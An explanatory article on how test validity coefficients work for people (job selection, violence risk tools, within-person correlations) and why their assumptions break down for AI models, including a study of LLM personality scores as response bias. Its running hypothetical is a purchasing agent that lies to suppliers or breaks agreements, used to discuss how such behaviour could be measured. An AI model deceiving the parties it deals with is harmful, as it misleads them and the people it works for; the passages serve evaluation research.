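# Differences between human test-takers and AI models when test scores are used to predict behaviour

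## What a validity coefficient means for people, and what it assumes

Psychologists use tests to forecast what people will do. Employers give applicants reasoning tests and interviews, and courts and prisons score offenders on checklists that estimate the chance of another violent crime. Psychologists usually judge such a test by its predictive validity, meaning how closely people's scores track their later behaviour. Karl Pearson and Charles Spearman worked out much of the arithmetic in 1903 and 1904, and many hundreds of studies of employees have applied it since.

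Researchers now give tests of the same kind to AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots and software agents. A model can fill in a personality questionnaire, place bets in a gambling task or play a cooperation game, and its developer would like to use the result to predict how the model will act once customers use it. But models are unusual test-takers because there are few of them and many are closely related. A model's behaviour also depends heavily on its instructions and the conversation. One model runs as millions of copies at once, and its developer can reset it or change it overnight. Whether the figures from human testing apply to models depends on the assumptions about people behind those figures.

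A test score is a number that summarises someone's answers or actions on a standard task. The criterion is a measure of the later behaviour that the test's user wants to predict, such as a supervisor's rating after a year on the job or a new conviction on a police record. The validity coefficient is the correlation, across test-takers, between test scores and the criterion. To compute it, a researcher converts each person's score and criterion value to standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below the group average, multiplies the two numbers, and averages the products across people. The result, r, ranges from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive one).

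### What r = .30 tells an employer

Suppose a test has a validity coefficient of .30, and both test scores and job performance follow a bell curve. Squaring the coefficient gives .09, so test scores account for 9% of the variance in performance. Employers rarely care about variance when deciding whom to hire, so the test may be more useful to them than this small percentage suggests.

Say 100 people apply and the employer hires the 20 with the highest scores. If the test were perfect, those 20 would perform, on average, 1.40 standard deviations above the average applicant. With r = .30, they would perform 0.42 standard deviations above, about as well as the applicant at the 66th percentile. The second gain is exactly 30% of the first, so the coefficient is probably most useful when read as the share of a perfect test's benefit that the real test provides. That share is worth having for a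 firm that hires thousands of people.

The results are less impressive for individuals. If the employer picks two applicants at random and predicts that the one with the higher score will be the better worker, it will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the people who score one standard deviation above average, about 38 in 100 are still below-average workers.

A correlation of r = .30 doesn't measure how well employees perform overall. If every employee's performance fell by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same, because it depends only on how employees compare with one another. An employer who needs to know whether the staff are good enough needs other evidence. The correlation also doesn't explain why high scorers do better. The same questions can yield a different r with other applicants or another criterion, so r isn't a fixed property of the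 test.

### Measurement error and range restriction

Two things make the correlation in a study smaller than the relation a researcher is after. One is measurement error. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that is not measurement error, and Spearman's attenuation formula shows what a lack of it does:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

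If the true correlation is .50, and the reliabilities are .80 for the test and .60 for the criterion, the observed correlation will average .50 × √(.80 × .60), or about .35. Even a perfect true correlation would average only about .69.

In employment research, the criterion is usually less reliable than the test. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and estimates of the reliability of a single supervisor's rating cluster around .52 or .60. Researchers therefore divide the observed correlation by the square root of that reliability, which raises the correlation by 39% or 29%, respectively. They don't correct for the test's unreliability, because employers must use the test with its errors.

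The other cause is range restriction: a narrower spread of scores in the sample than in the group on which the employer will use the test. An employer can only observe the performance of people it hired. If it hired the top half of applicants on the test, the standard deviation of scores among the hires is about .60 of what it was among the applicants, and a correlation of .30 among applicants shrinks to about .19 among the hires. The correction reverses this. With U for the applicants' standard deviation divided by the hires', it is

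corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here U is 1.67, and the formula corrects .19 back to .30. The algebra is undisputed, but calculating U requires the applicants' scores, which most studies don't have.

### The revised estimates

For two decades the standard reference on selection tests was a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which has been cited more than 6,500 times. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2022) re-examined the meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies) behind such figures and concluded that researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated a few of the numbers and explained what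 they mean for employers. The table gives five of the estimates, all for overall job performance. Its fourth column shows the 10th percentile of validity across settings, because a test may predict performance much less well for a particular employer than it does on average.

| Type of test | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | 10th percentile across settings | Main reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
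| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | .51 | .42 | .18 | Less correction for range restriction |
| Work sample (applicants do a piece of the job) | .54 | .33 | .21 | Newer meta-analysis |
| General mental ability | .51 | .31 | .13 | No correction for range restriction |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 | Second meta-analysis with a much lower result |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 | Newer meta-analyses |

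The right correction for range restriction depends on whether a study is predictive or concurrent. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and collect performance data later. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work for the firm. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent. Those employees almost never got their jobs through the test under study, so the range of their scores narrows only indirectly, to the extent that the test correlates with whatever the firm did use to hire them. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if this correlation is .50 or less, the spread of scores stays at 90% or more of its original width unless hiring is extremely selective. The right correction for a concurrent study is therefore usually well under 10%, but meta-analysts had been applying large values of U from the minority of predictive studies to all the studies.

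Schmidt and Hunter's figure for mental ability, .51, came from the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that the US Employment Service checked against supervisors' ratings in over 700 studies. For the jobs they relied on, the average observed correlation was .28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to .36. Hunter had no applicant data, so he pooled the workers from all jobs and used their spread of scores as the applicants' spread. This gave a U of 1.5 and raised the correlation to .51. Sackett and colleagues argue that a U of 1.5 would be possible only if firms had already hired on something that correlated .80 or more with the battery, which they find implausible. In 264 later studies with the same battery, U was 1.06. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction for spread, added other meta-analyses and arrived at .31.

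For structured interviews, the 1998 validity figure was corrected for range restriction using a ratio (U) that came from 14 of 245 studies. Without that correction, the old data give a validity of .37. A newer meta-analysis gives .45 after a partial correction, and the weighted average of the two estimates is .42.

The other three estimates fell for reasons that have little to do with range restriction. The estimate for work samples fell when a meta-analysis of 54 studies replaced an older narrative review. For conscientiousness, newer meta-analyses lowered the estimate to .19 in the first article, and the 2023 update raised it to .21. For integrity tests, the .31 in the table is the average of two careful meta-analyses, each with about 7,000 applicants, which found corrected validities of .44 and .18. Nobody has explained the gap, so .31 is not a settled estimate.

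### The case for larger corrections

Several psychologists reject the revision, especially for mental ability. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, set out conditions under which range restriction matters in concurrent studies too. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, a commentary on Sackett et al.'s 2023 article, argues that employers have long valued mental ability in hiring, so current employees may well have already been selected partly for it. It also objects that the new estimate ignores job complexity.

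Defenders of the old figures add that firms often re-examine tests they already use, and that dismissals, promotions and resignations narrow the workforce further. They note that Hunter took his standard deviations from the actual samples, whereas the revised estimate excludes those data on theoretical grounds. Observed correlations are also about the same in predictive and concurrent studies, which is hard to explain if restriction is severe in predictive studies and almost absent in concurrent ones. They object, too, that a deliberately "conservative" estimate is still biased. Some would put the figure above .51. Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued in 2006 that meta-analysts had been using the formula for direct restriction where restriction was indirect, and had therefore underestimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

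In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett and colleagues favour correction whenever a researcher has the information for it, though they say meta-analysts usually lack it. They accept that restriction can be serious when the earlier hiring method correlated above .70 with the test and the firm hired no more than one applicant in ten, but they doubt that the average study meets those conditions. Their most generous plausible correction for indirect restriction raises the validity coefficient for mental ability only from .31 to .34.

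The two camps agree on the raw correlations and the formulas, but disagree about how widely scores vary among applicants, most of whom were never tested. One reasonable compromise starts from evidence that scores vary about 10% less among applicants for a given job than across the whole workforce. This lowers Hunter's U from 1.5 to 1.35 and his corrected validity from .51 to roughly .46, so it removes only part of the correction. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, also say that using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools inflates estimates. Newer data favour the lower estimates. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports an observed correlation of .16 and a corrected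 one of .22, with the range restriction correction applied only to predictive studies. The critics suspected that an earlier version of that analysis drew on a skewed set of studies, and they have not conceded. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, affirm the case for continuing to use the tests.

The lower numbers look more credible for a typical employer today, mainly because they depend less on data that nobody collected. Testing is still useful if they are right. An employer who hires the top fifth on a mental ability test gains about 0.43 standard deviations of performance if validity is .31, compared with 0.71 if it is .51. The revision makes much less difference to firms that combine several tests. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of a weighted combination of six common tests at .61, compared with .66 on the older figures.

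### When the criterion is yes or no

Many outcomes are binary, such as whether a released prisoner commits another violent offence. For these, researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC). Each point on the curve represents a possible cut-off score and plots the share of prisoners who reoffend that the test flags against the share of those who don't reoffend that it flags. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen prisoner who reoffends scored higher than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. An AUC of .50 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

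Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) pooled 73 samples with 24,827 people and found a median AUC of about .72 for instruments that aim to predict violence. This means that if we pick one person who later offends and one who doesn't, the one who offends has the higher score about 72% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups and one person in five offends, an AUC of .72 corresponds to a correlation of about .31, close to that of the better employment tests.

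The correlation falls as the behaviour becomes rarer, even if the AUC stays the same. If one person in a thousand offends, the same AUC of .72 corresponds to a correlation of only about .03. The test ranks offenders above non-offenders as well as before, but almost no one with a high score will offend. Anyone comparing a figure from hiring with one for rare misconduct needs to know which measure each figure uses and how common each behaviour was.

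### Five assumptions, and a cooperation game

Suppose a developer wants to know how a new model will treat other parties. Before release, the developer has it play a few hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The model's cooperation score is the share of rounds in which it cooperates. The model then works as a purchasing agent, haggling with suppliers, answering complaints and dealing with other companies' software agents. The criterion is how often it lies to those parties or breaks an agreement with them, as recorded in the logs.

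Research on people offers little direct help in judging whether to expect a validity coefficient of .30 here, even for game-based tests. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for a body of validity evidence on gamified assessments to accumulate. The game is also very different from the job, and the tests that predict best for people tend to resemble the job. More fundamentally, the coefficients for people depend on five assumptions that go unmentioned because they usually hold well enough for human test-takers.

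1. Many independent test-takers come from a defined population. With 100 unrelated people, an observed r of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from .11 to .47. With 25 it runs from −.11 to .62, and if some of the 25 are near-copies of one another the true uncertainty is wider still. The quarrel over mental ability shows how much can hang on the choice of population even when everyone knows what an applicant is. For the cooperation score it isn't obvious what the population would be. It could be the models on sale today, or every version that a developer ever trained, or next year's models, which are the ones that matter for a forecast.

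2. Differences in score reflect the attribute that the test claims to measure. This is already shaky for people. Applicants have reasons to fake that current employees lack, and people under observation tend to show their best effort. In US Army research in the 1980s, soldiers carried out set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while an observer ticked off the steps; Sackett and colleagues treat the results as maximum performance, which can differ from what the same soldier does on an ordinary day. A model that has read a great deal of game theory may cooperate because it recognises the prisoner's dilemma, and that reveals little about how it would treat a supplier who has made an expensive mistake on an invoice.

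3. Those differences hold across situations. Someone who is more careful than a colleague in the test room should also be more careful in the warehouse. Human traits meet this standard only in part. Questionnaires that ask how people behave at work predict job performance better than questionnaires about behaviour in general: .23 against .09 for emotional stability, and .21 against .11 for extraversion. Everything a model receives before it acts, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far and its tools, makes up its context, and a developer can rewrite most of that in a minute. If model A cooperates more than model B under one set of instructions and less under another, a single cooperation score for each has no stable ranking to report.

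4. The person who took the test is the person who does the job, and that person changes slowly. Predictive studies take this for granted when they set a score beside a rating from months or years later. Mental ability and personality are fairly stable over such periods, though practice can improve a work sample or a job knowledge score. A developer may test one version of the purchasing agent and then ship another, or retrain it the following week. The name on the product can stay the same throughout.

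5. Each person supplies one criterion score, and one person's failure says little about another's. If 100 hires each have a one in ten chance of failing, the employer can count on roughly ten failures, give or take a few, and can plan for them. A hundred copies of one model have the same flaws. When a particular kind of supplier message leads one copy to break an agreement, it may well lead all the others to do the same, and the employer's arithmetic about averages no longer protects anybody. Copies also produce far more behaviour to measure than any employee could, so a developer can count broken agreements over millions of conversations where a supervisor would have filled in one rating form.

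## What a correlation across people says about one person

Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because they have had more practice. But when a typist speeds up, she makes more mistakes. The psychologist Ellen Hamaker uses this example to show that a correlation can be negative across people and positive within each person.

A validity coefficient is a correlation across people, which is what an employer needs for choosing among applicants. It's the wrong figure for predicting how one person's behaviour will change with the situation, because that depends on variation within the person.

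### Six studies that measured both

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) compared the two kinds of correlation in data from six earlier studies, with about 890 people in the United States and the Netherlands. In five of the studies, people rated their moods or symptoms one to ten times a day for six to 100 days. In the sixth, researchers recorded heart rate during a sleep study. At least four of the samples included people with a psychiatric diagnosis.

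In a table with a column for each person and a row for each report, the correlation between worry and depressed mood down one column shows whether that person worries more when more depressed. The correlation along one row shows whether people who were more depressed on that occasion were also more worried. Fisher and colleagues calculated both correlations for nine pairs of measures, using roughly as many reports as people where the data allowed.

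| Pair of measures | People | Average r across people (SD) | Average r within a person (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 78 | .75 (.07) | .47 (.23) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 78 | .71 (.08) | .40 (.22) |
| Fear and avoidance | 78 | .46 (.11) | .23 (.23) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | 69 | −.39 (.08) | −.35 (.22) |
| Positive and negative mood, personality disorders | 83 | .01 (.09) | .05 (.23) |
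| Positive and negative mood, depression trial | 63 | −.26 (.07) | −.33 (.28) |
| Positive and negative mood, mindfulness trial | 64 | −.50 (.09) | −.58 (.21) |
| Calm positive and negative mood, Dutch public | 535 | −.66 (.07) | −.46 (.21) |
| Excited positive and negative mood, Dutch public | 535 | −.43 (.08) | −.39 (.22) |

The averages roughly agree in some rows and differ a lot in others, while the standard deviations differ in every row. The standard deviation of correlations within people was 2.09 to 4 times that of correlations across people, and 2.84 times on average. (The abstract mistakenly describes this as a variance two to four times larger.) Removing the carry-over from one report to the next lowered the average ratio only to 2.56. Depressed mood and worry had a correlation of .71 across people, but their correlation within individuals ranged from −.11 to .89.

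The ratio is less informative than it looks. The spread across people measures how much the group's correlation varied between occasions, and values of .07 to .11 are about what chance produces in groups of 60 to 80. Larger groups would reduce this spread and raise the ratio, even if each person's moods stayed the same. The spread within people is better evidence that people differ. In the personality disorder sample, each person supplied about ninety reports, so chance alone would give correlations near zero a standard deviation of about .10. The observed standard deviation was .23, so people did differ in how their moods were correlated.

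Some of the gap between the averages is probably due to differences in the range of scores. The first sample combined 43 patients with 35 healthy volunteers, which widens the spread of scores across people and so tends to raise the correlation. A healthy volunteer whose worry barely changes all month has a narrow range of scores, which tends to lower her own correlation. Even so, the group correlation is still a poor description of her.

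People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 people individually and found that the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* cites similar evidence about personality from Peter Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell, who analysed questionnaires that individuals had each answered repeatedly. Psychologists usually sort differences between people into five broad traits, but the changes in one person over time do not necessarily fit the same five.

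### Ergodicity

The missing condition is called ergodicity, a term from statistical physics. A process is ergodic if following one member for a long time gives the same statistics as observing many members at one moment. For people, this requires everyone to follow the same process, so any lasting difference between two people's averages rules it out. It also requires the average and variability of that process to stay constant over time, but learning, ageing and illness change them.

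Molenaar argued in 2004 that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions, so a researcher who wants to know how a person works has to study that person repeatedly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reached a related conclusion in 2003 from the logic of measurement. When a psychologist explains test scores by a trait such as extraversion, the statistical model usually describes differences between people. It may explain why Anna talks more than Ben, but it doesn't follow that changes in Anna's extraversion make her talk more on Friday than on Monday. To claim that, the psychologist needs a model of Anna and data on her over time.

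Employers can still use tests to choose among applicants. Such tests are useful only when the process is *not* ergodic, because if every applicant's work followed the same process and varied around the same long-run average, there would be no better worker to find. But the fact that people who score higher behave better does not imply, as is often assumed, that whatever raises one person's score will make that person behave better.

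### Three models with correlations of +1 and −1

Developers may be tempted to take the same step with AI models, because they can easily change a model's instructions. Suppose a developer has three candidate models for the purchasing agent in the cooperation example. The test score is the percentage of prisoner's dilemma rounds in which the model cooperates, and the criterion is the percentage of agreements with suppliers that it keeps. The developer measures both under three sets of instructions. The table below gives invented results, with the test score first in each cell.

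| Instructions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be an agreeable partner" | 30, 10 | 60, 40 | 90, 70 |
| No guidance on tone | 20, 20 | 50, 50 | 80, 80 |
| "Bargain hard" | 10, 30 | 40, 60 | 70, 90 |
| Average | 20, 20 | 50, 50 | 80, 80 |

The correlation between test score and kept agreements is +1 across the three averages but −1 within each model. This could happen because a model cooperates more in the game when it acts agreeably, but also promises suppliers delivery dates and volumes it can't honour. When it bargains hard, it may promise less and keep most of its promises.

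A developer choosing among the models should pick C, and the test scores would lead to that choice. But suppose the developer already uses B and wants it to keep more agreements. Relying on the perfect correlation across models, the developer picks the instructions that raise B's cooperation score from 50 to 60, but the share of agreements B keeps falls from 50% to 40%.

Pooling all nine pairs doesn't help. The variance of the model averages is 600 and the variance inside each model is 66.7, on both measures, so

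pooled r = (600 − 66.7) / (600 + 66.7) = .80

This figure is a blend of the two relations, and its size depends on how much the models differ compared with the effect of the instructions. A later case examines this balance in eleven real models. The developer also cannot work out one correlation from the other. *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) uses simulations to illustrate that processes within people are independent of differences between them. Someone could reverse every within-model trend in the table without changing the bottom row.

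### A group's rate and one offender

Parole boards decide about one prisoner at a time, but risk instruments give them rates for groups. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, sorts offenders by score into nine categories. Of the 618 offenders in the data behind it, 192 committed another violent act during the follow-up. The share rose steadily from none of the 11 people in the lowest category to all 9 in the highest. In the fifth category it was 41 of 116, or 35%, but this leaves open whether a particular man in that category has a 35% risk.

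Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that nobody could use a risk category's reoffending rate to estimate one offender's risk with useful precision. For one category, they calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the rate. When they put a sample size of one into the same formula to represent a single offender, the interval widened to between 3% and 91%. Intervals for individuals in different categories overlapped almost completely. They concluded that the margins of error made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals, and that professionals should be extremely cautious with such instruments or perhaps avoid them.

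Hanson and Howard replied in 2010 that a wide interval is unavoidable when the outcome is yes or no. If a man's chance of reoffending is between 5% and 95%, a range that covers 95% of possible outcomes has to include both reoffending and not reoffending. They imagined a test that separated offenders with a 94% chance of reoffending from offenders with a 6% chance. Such a test would transform the prison system, yet the intervals for individuals in the two groups would still overlap. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether a test is good from the width of these intervals.

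Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, went further and denied that the calculation had any meaning. The formula uses the number of people who reoffended, which must be a whole number, but a rate of 35% in a sample of one gives 0.35. They also distinguished two meanings of "his risk". A man's *individualized* risk, which risk instruments supply, is the rate of reoffending among people with his score. His *individual* risk is his own probability of reoffending, which may differ from that of others with the same score.

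Observing one outcome per person can't reveal individual risks, however many people a researcher follows. Imrey and Dawid show why with two imaginary populations. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If two people are drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is .36, that exactly one does is .48, and that neither does is .16. The two populations also give identical probabilities for a sample of any other size.

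Repeated observation would distinguish the two populations. If each person were observed through five comparable periods, everyone in the second population would do the same thing all five times, while fewer than one in ten people in the first would. Doctors can do something like this with migraines or epileptic seizures, which recur in the same patient. Imrey and Dawid write that with violence, such repeated observation is "neither possible nor desirable".

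Imrey and Dawid have the stronger statistical argument. Hart, Michie and Cooke had already partly conceded one point in a 2007 reply to earlier critics. A board that detains people in the high categories and releases those in the low ones will prevent violence, even if it never learns which of the detained men would have offended. But Hart, Michie and Cooke have good reason to be uneasy, because men with the same score may differ widely in ways that the follow-up data can't show.

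A prediction about one person also depends on which group the analyst uses. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An analyst could use the death rate among men of Sam's age, among those who also smoke, or among those who smoke and exercise. Each group gives a different answer. Adding details makes the group more like Sam but also smaller, until only Sam is left and there is no rate to calculate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem. Dawid finds no general solution, though he thinks people can make and defend sensible choices in practice.

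### A test-taker that can start again

Even unlimited retesting wouldn't establish a person's initial risk of failing a test, because each attempt can change the risk on the next. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who can resit a statistics exam as often as he likes, and who becomes more confident with each pass and less confident with each failure. Dawid represents Karl's attempts as random draws from an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Over many draws the share of red settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Karl's failure rate over a thousand resits would therefore largely reflect luck in the early ones rather than his risk on the first attempt, which was one half.

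A developer can remove this problem for an AI model. Answering a question doesn't normally change a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so a new instance with the same context and no stored memory of earlier runs starts from the same state as the last one. Its answers can still differ, because models usually pick each word partly at random. The developer can run the same model version on the same supplier conversation 3,000 times and count how often the agent breaks the agreement. If it does so in 60 runs, its probability of breaking the agreement in that context is about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 2.6%. This is an individual risk in Imrey and Dawid's sense, estimated from the test-taker's own behaviour.

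Reruns can also distinguish two situations that look the same in an ordinary test. Suppose the developer tries 1,000 different supplier conversations once each, and the agent breaks the agreement in 20. It may have had a 2% chance of doing so in every conversation, or it may always break the agreement in those 20 and never in the other 980. These are Imrey and Dawid's two populations again, with conversations in place of offenders. Running each of the 20 failed conversations ten more times would show which is closer to the truth. With a uniform 2% chance, only about 18% of them would fail again at least once, whereas in the second case every rerun would fail.

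If failures cluster in certain conversations, the developer can look for what those conversations have in common and perhaps fix it. Until then, a customer whose supplier writes in a way that triggers the failure will encounter it repeatedly, even though the average failure rate is 2%.

The developer can also experiment on a single model by changing only one sentence of its instructions and running both versions a few thousand times. Karl can't sit the same exam twice with only the wording of question 3 changed, because he would remember the first sitting. For the three invented models, this method would have revealed the negative relation inside model B before the developer rewrote its instructions.

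The job involves suppliers who reply, so to test the model the developer has to replay recorded messages or simulate the suppliers. A poor simulation gives precise results that don't apply to real conversations with suppliers. The developer also has to reset tools and databases to the same state before each run. The results apply to only one model version, so the tests have to be repeated after each update.

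A larger limit is that reruns estimate the model's probability only in the contexts the developer chose. If a developer ran each of 200 supplier conversations 5,000 times and the agent never broke an agreement, those million runs would be strong evidence about those 200 conversations. But if the developer drew them at random from the agent's future work, up to about 1.5% of that work could still consist of conversations in which the agent breaks its word every time. To lower that figure, the developer would have to test more conversations rather than rerun the same 200.

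Before release, the developer can't draw conversations at random from the agent's future work, so it has to guess which ones will come up or borrow them from an earlier product. If every test conversation involved a polite human supplier, the million runs would give no direct estimate of what the agent does when another company's software threatens to cancel an order. To apply the results there, the developer must assume that the new conversation resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the agent's behaviour, which is the same kind of assumption Sam's insurer makes about Sam.

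## Fifty-six models take a personality and risk battery

Repeating a test thousands of times shows how often a model gives each answer, but not why. A model that agrees with "I worry about things" may have something like an anxious disposition, or it may agree with most statements. In the second case, its score is weak evidence about anxiety.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tried to separate these explanations in 56 models. They concluded that the models' scores on human tests differed mainly because some models lean towards one end of the answer scale and some towards the other.

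### The tests and the test-takers

Each of the 56 models counted as one test-taker. Forty-six were open, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Meyer and colleagues included nearly every chat-style model with between 1 and 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The other ten were proprietary: three Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and one model each from Google and xAI.

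The models took 29 tests, each measuring a single trait or facet. Five came from the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other 24 came from a battery on risk-taking, which mixes questionnaires with choices between gambles. For comparison, Meyer and colleagues used existing answers from 20,993 people who completed the personality questionnaire and 1,507 who took the risk battery in a laboratory.

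In the main condition, the researchers gave each question to a fresh instance of the model, with none of the other questions in its context. They used the same wording as for people and set the models to give their most probable answer every time, which removes random variation between runs.

### How reverse-keyed items expose a habit of answering

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a response bias that psychologists call acquiescence. To detect it, they include reverse-keyed items. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed for neuroticism because agreeing indicates more of it, while "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing indicates less. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but an acquiescent person agrees with both.

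Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 if answers run from 1 to 5. θ is the test-taker's level of the trait, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias, b, is positive for someone who leans towards the top of the scale and negative for someone who leans towards the bottom. Everything else goes into e, which the model treats as noise. Over many items e roughly averages out, leaving

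forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Someone with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 would average 4.5 on the forward items and 2.5 on the reverse ones. Adding half the difference between these means to the midpoint gives the trait level of 4. Subtracting the midpoint from half their sum gives the bias of 0.5.

The next step is to compare the two means across many test-takers. The covariance of two measures is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A higher trait level raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, whereas a higher bias raises both. When the algebra is multiplied out, the terms that mix trait and bias cancel:

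covariance = variance of b − variance of θ

If trait and bias are also unrelated across test-takers, both means have the same variance, namely the variance of b plus the variance of θ. Dividing by it turns the covariance into a correlation, r, and rearranging gives

bias share = variance of b / (variance of b + variance of θ) = (1 + r) / 2

A correlation of −1 means that test-takers differ only in the trait, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. At zero the two contribute equally.

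| Trait | r in people | r in models (95% interval) | r without five constant responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 (.58 to .83) | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 (.45 to .77) | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 (.69 to .88) | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 (.42 to .75) | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 (.51 to .80) | +.59 |

Bias therefore accounts for 9% to 16% of the variance among people and 81% to 90% among models. The last column shows that the five models that answered every question with the same number were not responsible for the result. Trouble with the word "not", which models often mishandle and reverse-keyed items often contain, was not responsible either, since dropping the reverse-keyed items with negations changed the correlations by .08 at most.

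"Bias" may be too dismissive a word for some of this. A chatbot trained to deny having feelings might disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" because both presuppose an emotional life. The formula would count that as bias, even though the model had responded to the content. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) offers some support for this possibility. Across 50 models and 45 human questionnaires, one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the between-model variance and was related to how much inner experience a model attributed to itself. But Meyer and colleagues also found strong response bias in the gambling tasks, where a reluctance to claim feelings can't easily explain a preference for option B.

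### Bias that looks like reliability

Psychologists often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between a test's items. If every item is forward-keyed, a tendency to agree raises all the answers together, and alpha rises as it would for a real trait.

Across the 29 tests, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average inter-item correlation in models, and at −.41 in people. On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of .61 and alphas between .85 and .96, which most psychologists would accept as good reliability. On balanced tests, the average inter-item correlation fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −.52. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten conditions, some of which showed the model its earlier questions or reversed the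 order of the answer options. The models' correlation with the proportion of reverse-keyed items stayed between −.83 and −.95.

A developer who put an alpha of .90 into Spearman's attenuation formula would conclude that errors in the test lowered the validity coefficient by only about 5%. But the formula does not account for a test that consistently measures the wrong thing.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same weakness if "cooperate" is always option A. A model that picks A in 80% of rounds, whatever the payoffs, scores 80% for cooperation. Swapping the labels in half the rounds would lower its score to 50% and reveal the bias toward A. The swap takes almost no extra work, so any developer who uses such a game should do it.

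### Choosing the profile by choosing the items

To score a reverse-keyed item, a psychologist flips the answer, so that a 4 becomes a 2. The flipped items then average θ − b, while the forward ones still average θ + b. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the test score is

score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

An imaginary model that is at the midpoint on every trait and has a bias of 1 would answer 4 to everything. Its neuroticism score would be 4 if all the items were forward-keyed, 3.6 if a fifth were reverse-keyed, 3 if half were, and 2 if all were. A company that wanted this model to look calm and outgoing could measure neuroticism with reverse-keyed items and extraversion with forward-keyed ones, and report scores of 2 and 4, while a critic could use the opposite keying and report 4 and 2.

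Meyer and colleagues made this comparison with real models by computing one profile from forward-keyed items and another from reverse-keyed items. On their index of bias, the average human scored .09, while individual models ranged from .15 to .99. Proprietary models averaged .23 and open ones .48. The profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 also shifted substantially.

The human figure looks better than it should, though, because Meyer and colleagues averaged people's answers before comparing the two profiles but assessed each model individually. Averaging let people who tend to agree and people who tend to disagree cancel each other out. One of the gambling tasks is also hard to interpret because its keying coincides with whether the gambles involve gains or losses. A model that gambles to avoid losses but plays safe with gains would look biased even if it were responding sensibly to the stakes.

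### Small models and capable ones

Half of the open models were small by current standards, with about 7.5 billion weights or fewer. Larger models in this group were slightly less biased, but the correlations between the logarithm of size and the amount of bias ranged from −.14 to −.25, and none was statistically significant.

The proprietary models were clearly better than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice that level on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, but less strongly than in the open models. Meyer and colleagues rightly treat those correlations as descriptive, because there were only ten proprietary models. The 81% to 90% range comes from a panel of mostly small models, so it probably overstates the problem for a developer choosing among three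 leading ones.

The panel also counts different sizes of the same model family as separate test-takers, so the intervals in the table are probably too narrow.

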